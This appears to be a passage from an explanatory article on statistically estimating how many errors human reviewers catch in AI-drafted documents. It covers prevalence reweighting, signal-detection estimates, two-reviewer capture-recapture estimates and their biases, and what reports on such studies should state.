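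- Within each group, people at work do as well as people in the study. No choice of weights can correct for the low stakes of the test environment.

Sampling error is a smaller worry here than the four assumptions. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the two groups, but if 750 testers saw the command early and 300 saw it late, adding the variances of the two groups' rates, each multiplied by its squared weight, gives a margin of about 2 points around the 8.6%. Any of the assumptions could easily be wrong by more than that.

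#### Correcting for prevalence

Prevalence is harder to correct for than position. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, excluded studies in which more than 10% of cases were cancers unless their results had been reweighted to the real prevalence. Reweighting corrects some figures, such as the share of a reviewer's flags that are right. If she catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct drafts, 65% of her flags are right when 20% of drafts are faulty, but only 13% when 2% are. Reweighting leaves her detection rate at 75%, because that rate is calculated only from the faulty drafts. It therefore can't undo the change in her behaviour that comes from seeing so many errors.

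There is a way round this if the company knows how often its reviewers flag drafts at work. The share they flag is:

prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

Suppose a study where many drafts are faulty measures reviewers' discriminability (d′) as 2. At work, 2% of drafts are faulty and reviewers flag 4% of all drafts. By the standard formulas, only a criterion of about 0.89 fits these figures, which means the reviewers catch about 55% of errors and wrongly flag 3% of correct drafts. The same reviewers might have caught 84% of errors in a study where half the drafts were faulty.

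An approval rate and d′ together give a usable estimate of the detection rate. The estimate barely depends on prevalence. If only 1% of drafts were faulty, it would be 57%. But it depends heavily on whether reviewers distinguish faulty drafts from sound ones as well at work as in the study. If haste lowers their d′ to 1.5, they catch about 37% of faulty drafts.

### Estimating errors that nobody planted

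In the earlier example, the overlap between Anna's and Ben's findings gave an estimate of the total number of errors. The method is often credited to the mathematician George Pólya, whose *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) considered two proofreaders, one who finds A misprints and one who finds B, with C found by both. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a journal editorial that traces the estimate to a 1949 paper by Chandra Sekhar and Deming, and adds that demographers use it to estimate vital events.

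1. Let M be the unknown number of errors, and p and q the chances that Anna and Ben catch any given one.
2. Anna should find about Mp errors and Ben about Mq. If they find errors independently, they should have about Mpq in common.
3. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives (Mp × Mq)/Mpq, which is M. So M is about AB/C.

If Anna finds 24 errors and Ben finds 20, and 12 of those are the same, there are about 24 × 20/12 = 40 errors in total. Together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so neither found the other 8 or so. Anna therefore caught about 60% of the errors (24/40) and Ben about 50% (20/40).

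Anna's 60% is based on only the 20 errors Ben found, of which she caught 12. With so few errors, the estimate has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. At 2% prevalence, Anna and Ben would each have to read about 2,000 drafts to get even this imprecise an estimate.

To measure ordinary work, the company should use Anna's normal decisions and have Ben read a random sample of all the drafts she reviewed, including those she flagged, without seeing her verdicts.

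#### Errors that are hard for both

The method's weak point is its assumption that Anna and Ben catch errors independently. Suppose the drafts contain 20 more errors that neither of them could recognise, perhaps because both learned the same outdated rule. Their counts would still be 24, 20 and 12, and the method would still estimate 40 errors. But the drafts would contain 60, and Anna would have caught 40% of them.

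Errors needn't be invisible to cause this. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy to catch and 20 hard. Anna and Ben each have a 90% chance of catching each easy error and a 10% chance for each hard one.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each person | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |

The estimate is 20 × 20/16.4, or about 24 errors, but there are actually 40. Each person seems to have caught 82% of the errors but caught only 50%.

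In general, Anna's estimated detection rate is too high by the covariance of p and q across errors, divided by Ben's average rate. The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one person tend to be hard for the other. Here it is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, and dividing by 0.5 gives the 32-point overstatement. The covariance will usually be positive for colleagues with the same training. If Anna specialises in figures and Ben in policy wording, it can be negative, and the method then understates their detection rates.

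False alarms also distort the estimate. If 4 of Anna's 24 "errors" were not errors and only she flagged them, the estimate should be 20 × 20/12, or 33, instead of 40. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists have the same problem with "ghosts", nonexistent animals that a mistake in a genetic test adds to the count and that nobody ever catches again. An expert should therefore confirm each reported error before anyone estimates the total.

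Chapman's version of the formula, (A + 1)(B + 1)/(C + 1) − 1, works even when two people find no errors in common, and it gives 39 for the original example. Software researchers have developed models for larger groups. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these models by whether they allow for differences in how hard errors are to find and in how skilled people are at finding them. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), such models need at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates. Few offices could assign that many people to the same drafts.

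Planted errors let the company check the two-person estimate with less effort. If it has planted 50 errors and the estimate for those is only 37, the method misses about a quarter of them. The company can then expect a similar shortfall for natural errors, provided that the planted ones vary in difficulty about as much.

### What a report should state

Medical journals have a standard checklist for studies of this kind. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, list 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a medical test should include, such as how participants were chosen, how the researchers established the truth, and a full table of right and wrong results. They stress that a test's detection and false alarm rates vary with the setting. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*,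 added or modified 18 items for studies of AI.

The 2015 list was written mainly for tests, so it has no item for how long people worked, what else they were doing or what consequences they would face for a mistake. Reader studies often omit even facts they could easily report. In 55% of the studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues examined, it was unclear whether readers knew how common the disease was. A report on human review of AI output should state at least the following, illustrated here with invented examples.

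| What to state | Example from the insurance company |
|---|---|
| What participants knew | Planted errors would appear during the year, but not when |
| Prevalence | 2% of drafts before planting, 3.5% during the test |
| Items per session | About 100 drafts a day |
| Item length | Mostly letters of 150 to 400 words; 5% were summaries of over ten pages |
| Time per item | Median 2 minutes for letters, 15 for summaries |
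| Other tasks | Phone calls and the reviewers' own cases |
| Stakes | No effect on pay; the software blocked planted drafts |
| False alarms | Reviewers flagged 9% of edited but correct drafts |
| Uncertainty | 83 of 185 errors caught (45%); 95% interval 33% to 57%, allowing for differences between the ten reviewers |

The report should also say who decided which drafts were faulty. The FDA advises against giving this task to the people whose reading is being tested.

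Another employer can adjust the result to its own mix of work only if the report gives the number of errors, and the number caught, separately for short and long documents and for early and late in the day. An insurer whose reviewers mostly check long summaries would learn little from the overall rate of 45%. It could use the rate for summaries if they contained enough of the 185 errors, but if summaries make up 5% of drafts, they would contain only about nine. A company that cares about long documents should therefore plant more errors in them and then weight the results to match the actual mix of documents.
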